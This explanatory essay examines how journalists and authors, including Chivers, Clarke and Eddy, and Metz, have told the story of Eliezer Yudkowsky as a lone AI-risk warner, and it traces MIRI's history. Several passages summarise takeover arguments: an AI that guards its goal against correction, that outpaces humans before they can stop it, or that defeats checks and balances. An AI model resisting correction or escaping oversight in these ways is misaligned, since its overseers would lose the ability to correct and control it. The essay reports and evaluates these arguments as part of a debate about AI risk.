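# How journalists and popular books have told the story of the lone AI risk warner

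## Who the early warners were and which accounts tell their story

Since the early 2000s, a small number of writers and researchers have warned that an AI system far more capable than people could kill everyone. For most of that time, the warning circulated on mailing lists, on blogs and in a few academic books. It reached a mass audience in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Journalists and authors who explain where the warning came from tend to focus on one man, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

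In the simplest version of the lone-warner story, Yudkowsky saw the danger before anyone else, he stood alone, others ignored him, and he turned out to be right. Writers who tell this story, or argue with it, give him very different roles: an eccentric, a prophet, the founder of a research field, or an unwitting helper of the industry he wants to shut down. The role a writer gives him also affects which facts they select.

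### Superintelligence, existential risk and alignment

Superintelligence means an AI system that surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly the range of abilities a person has. The case for expecting AI to surpass humans rests partly on precedent. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) note that within about a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never having won a match against a human professional to never losing one. They expect something similar across science, the economy and war. Critics find the concept vague. Just Tech's sceptical essay *The AI Apocalypse* says the "doomers" believe in a "quasi-magical entity". Kraus (2025) makes a milder objection in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*,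 a review of Yudkowsky's latest book, arguing that intelligence is not the same as power and that a very clever system would still have to get past security measures, human opponents and perhaps other AI systems.

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently takes control from them. A system pursuing almost any goal can do better with more energy, materials and computing power, and humans compete for those things. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," Yudkowsky wrote, as quoted in Arc magazine, but people are made of atoms that it could use for something else. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever,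 whom Bensinger and colleagues describe as the three most cited living scientists in the field.

People who take the risk seriously disagree widely about its size. Yudkowsky told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that there was a 99.5% chance of AI killing him. In his profile of Yudkowsky, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*, Roose puts his own estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10%. Hinton has called 10% within 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments, but in April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. These are personal judgements, and there is no agreed way to check them.

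Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Kraus explains clearly why this is hard. Instead of writing a modern language model line by line, engineers run an optimisation procedure over trillions of words, adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well. Nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured humans who survived and reproduced but produced humans who crave ice cream. Training an AI to be helpful might similarly leave it with a different goal. Kraus replies that AI companies can pause training, run tests and make changes, which nobody could do with evolution.

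### Yudkowsky's career

Yudkowsky, born in Chicago on 11 September 1979, grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family. He left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems and never went back. He read science fiction, taught himself computer science and found company online among the Extropians, futurists who hoped that technology would free people from limits such as ageing and death. Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute, recalls in the Roots of Progress newsletter that the institute's email list was discussing many ideas now considered prophetic as early as the early 1990s. The economist Robin Hanson, later Yudkowsky's main opponent in debates about AI, came from the same circle.

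The young Yudkowsky wanted to build advanced AI soon. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, aged 17. (The singularity is a hypothetical point when AI overtakes human intelligence.) On 1 January 2000 he posted "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians and two other mailing lists. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew the teenage Yudkowsky and was later research director at his institute, told Roose that Yudkowsky seemed to consider himself "the only person on the planet smart enough to create AGI".

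The first message on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and the far future, went out on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four". On 27 July that year, Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became MIRI in January 2013. A participant in the SL4 discussions, writing years later in *My recollection of how this all got started*, remembers Yudkowsky talking about "Friendly AI" from about the beginning of the list, and the members coming to see that they were "all too stupid to help". "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's early name for what people now call aligned AI.

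MIRI says in its own history that its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky recognised the alignment problem between 2000 and 2003. Journalists who profile him like this reversal, because the man who set out to build such an AI became the man who wants it banned. The record is a little less dramatic, since he was thinking about friendliness well before 2003. The mission on the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006, as Timelines reproduces it, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. The assumption he gave up was that a mind more intelligent than any human's would also have better morals. Once he dropped it, friendliness became something that engineers would have to achieve, with no guarantee that they could.

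Most information about this change of mind comes from Yudkowsky himself. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index of his autobiographical posts by Yudkowsky and Ruby, places it in "a rough time period of 2000-2003". He wrote the posts some years later, including *My Naturalistic Awakening* on 25 September 2008, and told the story partly as a lesson for his readers in how a clever person goes wrong.

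The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel became a major donor. Yudkowsky later introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to Thiel. In a 2003 message to SL4, Yudkowsky had mentioned a plan for a book on rationality, which seems to have been meant partly to attract the "extremely bright programmers" he thought the institute needed. The book became a long run of blog posts for a wider public, known as the Sequences, which he wrote largely on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson had started in November 2006. In February 2009 he used those posts to start LessWrong, a community site about reasoning, decision-making and AI. The people who gathered around the essays and the site call themselves rationalists. In 2009 the institute described LessWrong as a key venue for recruitment.

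His most widely read work from this period is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. It appeared in instalments from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015 and runs to more than 600,000 words. Several of MIRI's larger donors discovered the institute through it. Roose writes that he still regularly meets employees of leading AI companies who say, with some embarrassment, that the book inspired their choice of career.

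In April 2013 MIRI announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on mathematical research. That research went slowly, and by 2020, according to MIRI, its leaders doubted that their work or anyone else's would succeed in time. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". Because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, it caused lasting confusion about whether he meant it. The title and one of the answers in the post were jokes, but the forecast was serious. Roose describes the post as announcing a real shift in strategy towards helping people accept their fate. MIRI lists no such strategy for those years, only write-ups on AI risk and a series of dialogues with other alignment researchers.

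In 2023, after ChatGPT had started a much broader public discussion of human extinction from AI, Yudkowsky wrote an article for TIME calling for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and MIRI moved much of its effort from research to communication. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he published with Soares in 2025, came out of that shift.

### Nick Bostrom and Nate Soares

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) presented the arguments in academic form and drew on Yudkowsky's work. Bostrom also popularised the field's best-known thought experiment, in which an AI destroys humanity to make more paper clips. Yudkowsky maintains that it is based on a misunderstanding of one of his ideas.

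Nate Soares worked as an engineer at Google and Microsoft before joining MIRI, became its executive director in 2015 and is now its president. He was among the first to use the term "AI alignment", in 2014, according to *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview in the Brazilian magazine Exame. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* reports that in October 2026 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 50% and said he does not save for retirement.

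### The four claims in the lone-warner story

The story sounds like a single claim, but it contains four, and each needs its own evidence.

- First: nobody had publicly warned of the danger from superhuman AI before Yudkowsky did. This is a question about dates, and it has to reckon with earlier figures such as the mathematicians I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.
- Alone: for a substantial period he had no real company in the warning. Someone can be first and gain allies within a year, or come late to a cause and still stand alone in it.
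- Ignored: the people who could have acted on the warning did not listen. Much depends on which people a writer has in mind, whether AI researchers, company founders, governments or the general public.
- Right: the danger is what he says it is. A weak version holds that advanced AI poses some risk of extinction. His own version is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die.

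Few published accounts state all four outright. MIRI claims to have been "among the first" to recognise superintelligence as the most important event of the century, and makes the narrower claim that it was the first organisation to work on alignment as a technical problem. Roose also writes "among the first", though he adds that Yudkowsky "more or less invented" the field of AI safety. The image of the loner is older than either account. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan admits that he once took Yudkowsky for a disciple of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and corrects himself by calling him "no one's follower". Horgan is describing Yudkowsky's temperament, but a reader might take the phrase as a claim about history.

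Roose's profile contains evidence both for and against the idea that Yudkowsky's warnings were neglected. Roose recalls a time when serious scientists thought rogue superintelligence too far-fetched to worry about, but he also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have cited Yudkowsky's ideas. Kraus considers the strong version of Yudkowsky's claim unproven. He thinks it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens in the world before anyone builds one.

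### The main retellings

A retelling is a published account, by a journalist or by the warner himself, of how the warnings about AI began. The main ones, in order of publication, are:

- 23 November 2015: Raffi Khatchadourian, "The Doomsday Invention", a long magazine profile of Bostrom by a staff writer at the New Yorker.
- May 2017: Richard A. Clarke and R. P. Eddy, *Warnings*, a book by two former US national security officials about experts whose predictions of disaster went unheeded, with a chapter on Yudkowsky.
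- June 2019: Tom Chivers, *The AI Does Not Hate You*, a book about the rationalists by a British science journalist, a sympathetic outsider who went to California to meet them.
- March 2021: Cade Metz, *Genius Makers*, a history of modern AI by a New York Times technology reporter, in which Yudkowsky is a minor character.
- April 2025: Adam Becker, *More Everything Forever*, a book by a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, and a hostile critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future.
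- 4 August 2025: Cade Metz, "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", a New York Times article on the rationalists as a movement, again by an outsider.
- 12 September 2025: Kevin Roose, "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down", a profile by a New York Times columnist who met Yudkowsky several times and shares some of his worry.
- 16 September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers by the warners themselves.

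## Outsiders who might be right: Tom Chivers's 2019 book and its forerunners

Khatchadourian, Clarke and Eddy, and Chivers are all outsiders who report how odd the people warning about AI can seem, but take their argument seriously enough to ask whether they might be right. This approach is sound because a person's manners, schooling and love life tell you almost nothing about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Most readers will never work through the arguments themselves, so a patient outsider can do it for them.

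Tom Chivers's 2019 book, *The AI Does Not Hate You*, presents Yudkowsky as an outsider who might be right. Khatchadourian had earlier written about Bostrom, and Clarke and Eddy had drawn up a checklist for deciding whom to believe when people warn of disaster.

### The New Yorker on Nick Bostrom

Khatchadourian's profile appeared a year after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Conn (2015) summarized it in *From The New Yorker* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. According to Conn, Khatchadourian traces Bostrom's interest in human extinction to the 1990s and compares it to an insurance agent's interest in risk. Bostrom did not believe doomsday was imminent, but he argued that extinction would be so bad that even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth an enormous amount.

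This argument gives readers a reason to take a strange worry seriously without believing that it will come true. But it would also justify attention to almost any far-fetched catastrophe with large enough stakes, so it cannot show that AI is the one to worry about. Bostrom came to AI gradually. He had planned a book on every kind of existential risk, natural and man-made, but the chapter on AI took over.

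Bostrom is not alone in this account. Elon Musk and Bill Gates had praised his book, and in January 2015 researchers discussed AI safety at a conference in Puerto Rico that helped launch a research programme backed by Musk. Conn also credits Bostrom with introducing the concept of existential risk. A magazine profile needs a central character, and readers can easily mistake the choice of character for a finding about history. Someone who knew the subject only from the New Yorker would probably have named Bostrom, not Yudkowsky, as the man who raised the alarm.

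The people in the profile seem to have been happy with it. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute announced it to its readers, Conn recommended it highly, and Bostrom still links to it from his website as background, labeled "old".

### Clarke and Eddy's test for Cassandras

In Greek myth, Cassandra could foresee disasters but nobody believed her. Clarke had some experience of this, as one of the US officials most worried about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. He and Eddy begin *Warnings* with seven past disasters. In their view, an expert had predicted each one and the authorities had ignored the warning. Ivor van Heerden, deputy director of a hurricane research centre at Louisiana State University, modelled storm surges around New Orleans and concluded that the levees could not withstand a hurricane as powerful as Katrina turned out to be. Harry Markopolos, a quantitative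 analyst, went to the US financial regulator six times with evidence that Bernie Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme.

From these cases Clarke and Eddy derive what they call the Cassandra Coefficient. The security analyst Joshua Sinai explains the method in The Washington Times' *Warnings* (2017). It has four components, which break down into 24 factors, and the user scores each component as high, medium, low or absent. Clarke went through the components in a video for Big Think:

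- The warning. People find it easier to dismiss a threat if it is very large, very complicated or has never happened before.
- The decision-makers. It may be unclear who has the power to act. Those who do have it may not understand the evidence, or may have other plans that the warning would disrupt.
- The predictor. Clarke considers this the most important component. He looks for an internationally recognised expert who works from data, has typically never predicted a disaster before and feels a personal duty to raise the alarm.
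- The critics. Clarke asks whether they find fault with the data or simply reject the warning out of hand.

At a talk reported in *Why we should welcome warnings* (MIT News), Clarke added that real Cassandras give their data to other experts and invite them to prove it wrong.

The second half of the book applies the method to living people, with Yudkowsky as the candidate for AI. In a commentary for the technology site GeekWire, Clarke and Eddy describe him as a "divisive figure" who is well known in academia and Silicon Valley. He told them that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away, and that nobody could know which until it was too late. Clarke and Eddy compare such warnings to those of the engineers who foresaw the failure that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They ask whether Yudkowsky is a modern-day Cassandra but leave the question open.

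Clarke is more confident about today's warners as a group. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, he writes that society is failing to act on advice from experts "who are very likely to be right". Their subjects include AI, gene editing, asteroid impacts and antibiotic-resistant disease. He wants a National Warning Office in the White House to look for such experts.

Yudkowsky meets some of Clarke's criteria much better than others. His warning easily meets the ones that explain why people ignore warnings, since nothing like superintelligence has existed before, no single authority could stop it, and most people know the idea from films. Clarke says that people giggle at warnings about asteroids because they have seen Bruce Willis blow one up. Yudkowsky also plainly feels a duty to warn. He does much worse on expertise and data, because he had no formal training and could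 hardly have collected measurements of a machine that did not exist.

AI was not the first disaster Yudkowsky predicted. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalls for the Guardian that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. That is true, so a clean record is a poor test of whether a warning is correct.

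Clarke has a partial answer to the lack of data. He calls scientists' reluctance to draw conclusions before they have the usual experimental evidence "scientific reticence". The climate scientist James Hansen told him that meeting that standard for sea-level rise would require melting Greenland. Yudkowsky argues against waiting for proof in the same way, but he had no earlier superintelligence to cite, while Hansen could cite a warm period more than 100,000 years ago when the seas were several metres higher.

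A deeper problem is that accounts differ on what the coefficient measures. Freedenberg (2017), in *Warnings*, a short review for Shelf Awareness, describes it as a way to assess the risk that decision-makers will ignore a warning. Clarke says it helps to tell "who's right and who's Chicken Little". These are different because officials also ignore cranks, often for good reasons. The word "Cassandra" obscures the difference, since the Cassandra of the myth was by definition both ignored and right. Anyone who calls Yudkowsky a Cassandra therefore asserts that he is ignored and that he is right, which are two of the four claims in the lone-warner story.

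Peter McCluskey, a professional investor with long-standing ties to the rationalists, is sceptical in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018). He applied the coefficient to the Madoff case and scored the predictor high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low. Based on those scores, he would have given a correct warning fairly low priority. He also points out that thousands of competent people warn about problems at particular companies, and that he can see too little difference beforehand between those who turn out to be right and those who turn out to be wrong. Clarke and Eddy picked their seven cases after the disasters happened, and they give only a little space to failed warnings, such as the "population bomb" forecasts of growing famine in the 1970s.

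McCluskey is kinder about the AI chapter, which he thinks does "a fairly good job" of portraying Yudkowsky's concerns but makes two significant errors. Clarke and Eddy claim that nearly every relevant scientist expects an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, within seventy years. McCluskey says fewer than half do. The mistake makes Yudkowsky look much better supported than he was. Clarke and Eddy also write that Yudkowsky hopes to control such an AI through "checks and balances". McCluskey replies that in the scenario Yudkowsky fears, this would work about as well as mice trying to control humans by setting up checks and balances among the humans.

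### Chivers among the rationalists

While Clarke and Eddy concentrate on what sort of person is giving the warning, Chivers set out to judge the argument. In *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* (originally titled *The AI Does Not Hate You*), Chivers (2019) writes that it would have been "extremely easy" to write a book mocking the rationalists, but he did not want to. He had worked at BuzzFeed and had some training in academic philosophy, and he began as a sceptic. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Book Review*, an October 2019 post on his blog, that nobody had written a whole book about the modern rationalist community before.

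Chivers went to the San Francisco Bay Area and met many of the community's leading figures. Yudkowsky, the most famous of them, apparently agreed only to answer technical questions by Skype. Buck Shlegeris, a young MIRI employee, told Chivers that a book on the subject could be good, and that he was confident he could write it if he could jump into Chivers's body. Another senior rationalist refused to go on the record. He feared that if too many people heard about AI risk, it would become, like IQ, the subject of endless political arguments that have little to do with the science. He also doubted that a group of nerdy white men from California were its best advocates. Chivers also spoke to critics, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

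The original title comes from Yudkowsky's line about the AI that neither hates nor loves you but has other uses for your atoms. The line contradicts the popular idea of a machine that wakes up, resents its makers and rebels. One Goodreads reviewer had assumed that the rationalists feared such a machine. He learned from the book that they fear an AI that follows the wrong instructions to the letter, which he found even more far-fetched. The later title moves the emphasis from the machine to the people, and another Goodreads reviewer welcomed the change because it described the contents better.

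Chivers opens with AI risk and the case for caring about the distant future, then gives short chapters to common errors in human reasoning and to the rationalists' methods. He leaves the related effective altruism movement and most of the criticism of the community for later, and in the last chapters he returns to AI and to his own state of mind. This order helps the rationalists, because readers meet their best argument before hearing about their unusual relationships. It is also fair, because whether the argument is true does not depend on how its supporters live.

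The argument is roughly that if alignment fails, an AI will pursue a goal its makers did not want, and that a capable AI would also protect that goal from change. Chivers makes the point in a chapter title, which says that if a player stops caring about chess, that will not help him win any games. A machine built to win at chess therefore has reason to resist anyone who tries to make it care about something else. An AI's abilities might also pass through the human range very quickly, since the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein may be tiny on the scale that matters. People would then have little time to notice that the goal was wrong before the AI could stop them from correcting it.

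McCluskey, who also reviewed the book, notes in *Book review* (2019) that Chivers gives only vague hints about why other AIs could not stop a bad one. Many leading rationalists think that the first system past some threshold, perhaps human-level intelligence, would gain a decisive advantage over all its rivals. As McCluskey says, this is controversial. The case for a single, final catastrophe depends on this claim, among others, so a reader who finishes the book without seeing a clear argument for it has reason to be less worried than Yudkowsky.

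### The cult charge

By 2019 some critics were calling the rationalists a cult. David Wood (2019), in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*, describes this as the extreme version of a broader complaint that people who worry about superintelligence are egotists, or are philosophers and businessmen with no real expertise in AI. Some of Chivers's interviewees made the accusation to him directly. One said the community was a sex cult, and another said it was a way of making money.

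In reply, Chivers borrows an idea that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and probably the most popular rationalist blogger, calls the "noncentral fallacy". Martin Luther King broke the law, so he was technically a criminal. But people disapprove of criminals because they picture someone greedy who preys on the innocent. King was nothing like that, so calling him one invites disapproval he did not earn. Chivers thinks "cult" works the same way when people apply it to LessWrong. The community has odd customs, a revered founder and a belief about the end of the world, but those features alone do not make cults harmful.

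This is a reasonable answer to the use of the word as an insult. It does not settle whether the community also has any of the harmful features, which takes evidence about how it treats members and handles dissent. It is also awkward that Chivers's defence of the rationalists comes from a rationalist essay. Tom H., a hostile Goodreads reader, complains of a similar pattern in the chapters on superintelligence. His impression is that Chivers usually found the objections in the same places as the original arguments and always had the rationalists' answer ready. He also thinks Chivers spends too much of the book on the sex-cult charge and barely examines the better question of why so many of the community's "rational" conclusions match what its members already preferred.

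Chivers does put hard questions to the people he meets. One interviewee told him that a group of people with similar personalities can catch a bad idea the way a field of identical plants can catch a virus. When Chivers asked whether the worry about AI might be such an idea, the man said he was not sure, but that it was worth worrying about. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's old opponent, makes another strong criticism in the book, comparing the movement's founders to the staff of Xanadu, an earlier software project. He said they insisted on doing everything differently because they were "creative types and full of themselves".

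Chivers also separates the community's strangest ideas from its central one. According to his publisher, Hachette Book Group, the book explains why readers probably don't need to fear a future AI that resurrects copies of their minds to torture them, but perhaps should worry about paper clips.

### A small chance that they saved the world

In the book's most personal scene, towards the end, an instructor named Anna leads Chivers through "internal double crux", an exercise in which a person voices two conflicting attitudes in turn. The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to the community, teaches the technique. Speaking for his sceptical side, Chivers says he can picture his children growing up in a world damaged by climate change, where one is a doctor and the other a journalist. He cannot picture them in a world with superintelligence, and he could not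 advise them on how to live there. "I'm scared for my children," he says, and finds that he is crying.

The scene shows that Chivers had resisted the argument because he mistook his revulsion for a reason to disbelieve it. Discovering this removed an obstacle to belief but added no evidence that the danger is real, since a frightening idea can also be false. It also matters that he made the discovery in a rationalist exercise with an instructor from the community he was investigating.

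Chivers's judgement of the evidence is much cooler. He thinks the chance that AI will destroy humanity is too high to ignore, but he does not think it is certain to happen. According to Gavin, a sympathetic Goodreads reader, Chivers finally defers to the opinions of AI researchers, which works out at about a 14% chance of catastrophe, with very large error bars. Gavin calls this a big change for someone who started below 1%, though he believes the book's arguments justify a larger one.

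*The AI Does Not Hate You*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Chivers's verdict on the rationalists. He sees a "small but non-negligible probability" that people will one day look back and think the rationalists saved the world. This is different from the probability of catastrophe, because the rationalists would deserve that credit only if the danger was real and their warning helped humanity escape it.

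Chivers divides the credit between Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the SL4 mailing list and LessWrong, a website where thousands of people argued with one another. He also writes that sensible, grown-up people were by then discussing AI as an existential risk, "not just fringe nerds on an email list". He thus rejects "alone", one of the four claims in the lone-warner story, and treats "ignored" as out of date by 2019. He assigns a modest probability to "right".

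The book is less balanced than this verdict implies. Gavin and another Goodreads reader think Chivers overemphasises Yudkowsky. Gavin names several researchers whose work influenced him more, including Katja Grace and Anders Sandberg, who get only one passing mention each. Yudkowsky wrote the most quotable sentences and has the most unusual life story, so even a writer who credits a group can end up giving much of his book to one man.

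### What reviewers found accurate and what they missed

McCluskey, mostly an insider since 2012, read the book to see how the movement looked from outside. He normally avoids books by science writers because he expects good stories and shallow understanding, but Chivers surprised him by reading widely and writing only about things he understood. McCluskey's usual reaction was "that's close, but not quite right", and he mostly blamed the rationalists for either explaining an idea badly or being confused about it themselves. He concluded that the book was a close substitute for one that Chivers and Yudkowsky might have written together, a description that a critic could also use against it.

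Chivers calls Yudkowsky and the rationalists "thoroughgoing utilitarians", people who judge actions by the total well-being they produce. McCluskey replies that the leading rationalists do judge actions by their consequences but mostly avoid committing to such a specific theory. Chivers also ends seven chapters on bias by warning that knowing about biases can make a person more biased, then moves on as though this raised no problem. McCluskey thinks that the training at the Center for Applied Rationality is the community's attempt to solve that problem, and that Chivers describes perhaps 3% of the training, very well, without noticing the connection.

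Aaronson calls the book "a triumph". He says almost every earlier outsider had rated the rationalists on a scale from quirky to offensive, while Chivers tried to rate their ideas from true to false. Chivers thanked him in the comments for understanding the book's aim. But Aaronson also appears in it. Chivers sympathetically retells how feminist bloggers attacked Aaronson in 2014 over a comment about his fear of approaching women, and how Scott Alexander defended him. Aaronson says the affair was one of the things that drew him closer to the community.

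Wood finds the book "friendly, fair-minded, and (occasionally) critical". About half of it was familiar to him and a fifth was quite new, but it didn't change his mind, because he already worried about superintelligence and had learned much from LessWrong.

All three reviewers are good judges of whether Chivers describes the rationalists accurately, but they are less useful on whether he is too kind to them. The amateur reviews on Goodreads help with that question, although their writers have no special authority. Tom H. calls the book "half science reporting, half fan letter". A reader who sympathises with the rationalists complains more precisely that Chivers never says what MIRI has produced or how other scientists assess it. This reader also wonders whether he enjoyed the book merely because it was nice to people he thinks deserve kinder treatment.

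### Sympathy and access

A journalist who wants to explain a small, wary community needs its members to talk to him, and they have less reason to if he might ridicule them. Those conversations can make him like them, and he hears their answers to every objection at length. Aaronson predicted readers would say that Chivers understood the rationalists so well, and endorsed so much of their worldview, that he must secretly be one of them.

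Aaronson replies that Chivers constantly challenges the people he meets, often with objections that would refute their worldview if they were right, and that the rationalists enjoy it. Chivers's limited access to the leadership gives this defence some further support. Yudkowsky answered only technical questions and the senior rationalist stayed off the record, so Chivers was hardly repaying them for generous access. Distance from the subjects has drawbacks too. Tom H. prefers Elizabeth Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a hostile book about the same people, because it contains new ideas, but he concedes that neither writer set aside their preconceptions.

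The objection is stronger against some parts of the book than others. Anyone can check the argument about AI against published work, and Chivers's friendliness doesn't weaken it. His account of the people and his choice of opponents depend much more on whom he met and how they treated him. Even Gavin, who recommends the book to anyone, found that several of the critics in it made obviously poor arguments. He says there were better critics, including an anonymous blogger who argues that solving alignment would mean solving ethics and decision theory at once, though he allows that anonymous bloggers may not suit a mass-market book.

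## The leader of a belief: Cade Metz's histories and the newspaper profile

Chivers tried to find out whether the rationalists were right. A newspaper reporter can leave that question open and still have a good story, because people with money and power believed Yudkowsky and acted on what he told them. In such a story, he matters as the leader of a belief, whatever the merit of his argument. Cade Metz takes this approach throughout his recent work for the New York Times, and Kevin Roose takes it in part in his profile of Yudkowsky.

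The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a good case for the approach in Programmable Mutter's *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, a review of Adam Becker's hostile book. The Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money on alchemists who were looking for the Philosopher's Stone. Although the stone did not exist, his subjects had reason to care what the alchemists told him. Farrell thinks ideas about superhuman AI would be only a curiosity if they weren't changing what governments do. He says the Biden administration bet national security on the belief that AGI was close. Reporters can also check influence, by finding out who gave money, who took which job and who sat on which board, while nobody can yet check whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

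The approach goes wrong if a reporter promises to set aside whether a belief is true and then implies that it is false, as Metz's critics accuse him of doing.

### *Genius Makers*

Metz's first book, *Genius Makers*, was published more than a year and a half before ChatGPT and has different heroes. Its publisher, Penguin Random House, presents it as the story of two researchers who "changed everything". Geoffrey Hinton was a 64-year-old professor who didn't drive or fly because he could no longer sit down, but he still crossed North America at the decisive moment. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, vowed to build a machine that could do anything the human brain could.

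In the book's familiar plot, a few people on the fringe of science believe in something that others dismiss as a technology of the distant future, and they turn out to be right. This is very close to the lone-warner story, except that the neglected visionaries are the people who built AI. Yudkowsky has only a minor part. Penguin Random House's blurb lists the book's "very human concerns" as privacy, security, bias and prejudice, and doesn't mention extinction. The blurb is advertising, but it is a fair guide to what a publisher expected ordinary readers to worry about in 2021.

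Hinton, one of the heroes, became a warner himself two years later. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Metz broke the story. Hinton's background matters for what Metz wrote next, because Hinton had spent his career building neural networks and had not drawn on Yudkowsky's essays.

### A temple in Berkeley

Metz moved the warners to the centre in *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, published in The New York Times on 4 August 2025. The article is about Lighthaven, the rationalists' unofficial headquarters, a former hotel in Berkeley with five buildings, a rose garden and stained-glass windows. A company owned by the organisation behind LessWrong had bought it about three years earlier for $16.5 million. Metz calls it a "temple" in his first sentence and "a modern day temple" later.

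Metz reports plenty of evidence for the comparison with religion. Every Tuesday evening people meet at Lighthaven to read and discuss the Sequences, "almost like a Bible study". Each December hundreds of people celebrate the winter solstice with songs and stories about the fate of the world. At the most recent celebration the master of ceremonies, Ozy Brennan, told the audience that if humanity failed to deal with nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, all the children would die and so would everyone else. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister who teaches theology at Villanova University, told Metz that religion is "text and story and ritual" and that the rationalists have all of these. Her definition is broad enough to include many political parties and football clubs.

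Metz's evidence of the rationalists' influence is more important. He writes that their philosophy has influenced Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who leads safety work at a US government centre for AI standards. Together with the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, the rationalists have put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies, laboratories and think tanks. In late 2023 OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and Metz traces this to board members with ties to the two movements who said they could not trust Altman. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher at McGill University and Meta, told Metz that a summer programme held at Lighthaven had become a more important way into AI safety than academia.

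If these facts are right, the public has good reason to know about the movement, but some of them are stronger than others. Money and board votes leave records, while "influenced by" is vaguer, and Metz does not show what Legg or Amodei would have done differently if they had never read Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky is the founder in this story, but Metz does not quote him. Joseph remembers a sign on a locked door at Lighthaven that read "Eliezer Yudkowsky's Office", and says that "all of this feels mythic". Metz also doesn't quote anyone on whether the argument about AI is sound. Delio discusses ritual, an anthropologist discusses how the movement spreads its ideology, and Joseph, the one AI researcher who might have judged the argument, describes how the place felt. Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, comes closest when he says that cultish religions get people to ignore present problems and focus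 on "some fantastical future", but he gives no reason for calling that future fantastical.

Metz begins his most revealing sentence with "Whether they are right or wrong in their near-religious concerns about A.I." and then writes that the tech industry is reckoning with their beliefs. The first half leaves open whether the concerns are true, but "near-religious" gives many readers a reason to doubt them.

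Other writers soon made the comparison harsher. The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley* quotes Metz's opening, but its headline changes his "techno-religion" to a "tech cult" and his hotel to a "compound", a word many readers will associate with armed sects.

### Metz's defence

Eight days after the article appeared, Zack M. Davis, a long-time rationalist who has also written critically about the community, interviewed Metz. Davis (2025), *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, contains the edited transcript. Davis later published their emails and a second recorded conversation, held on 2 October 2025. Michael Vassar, who once ran the Singularity Institute, and Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, also took part in that conversation. Few journalists let a source question them at such length on the record. The transcripts come from one side of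 the argument, but Metz gets to explain himself in them.

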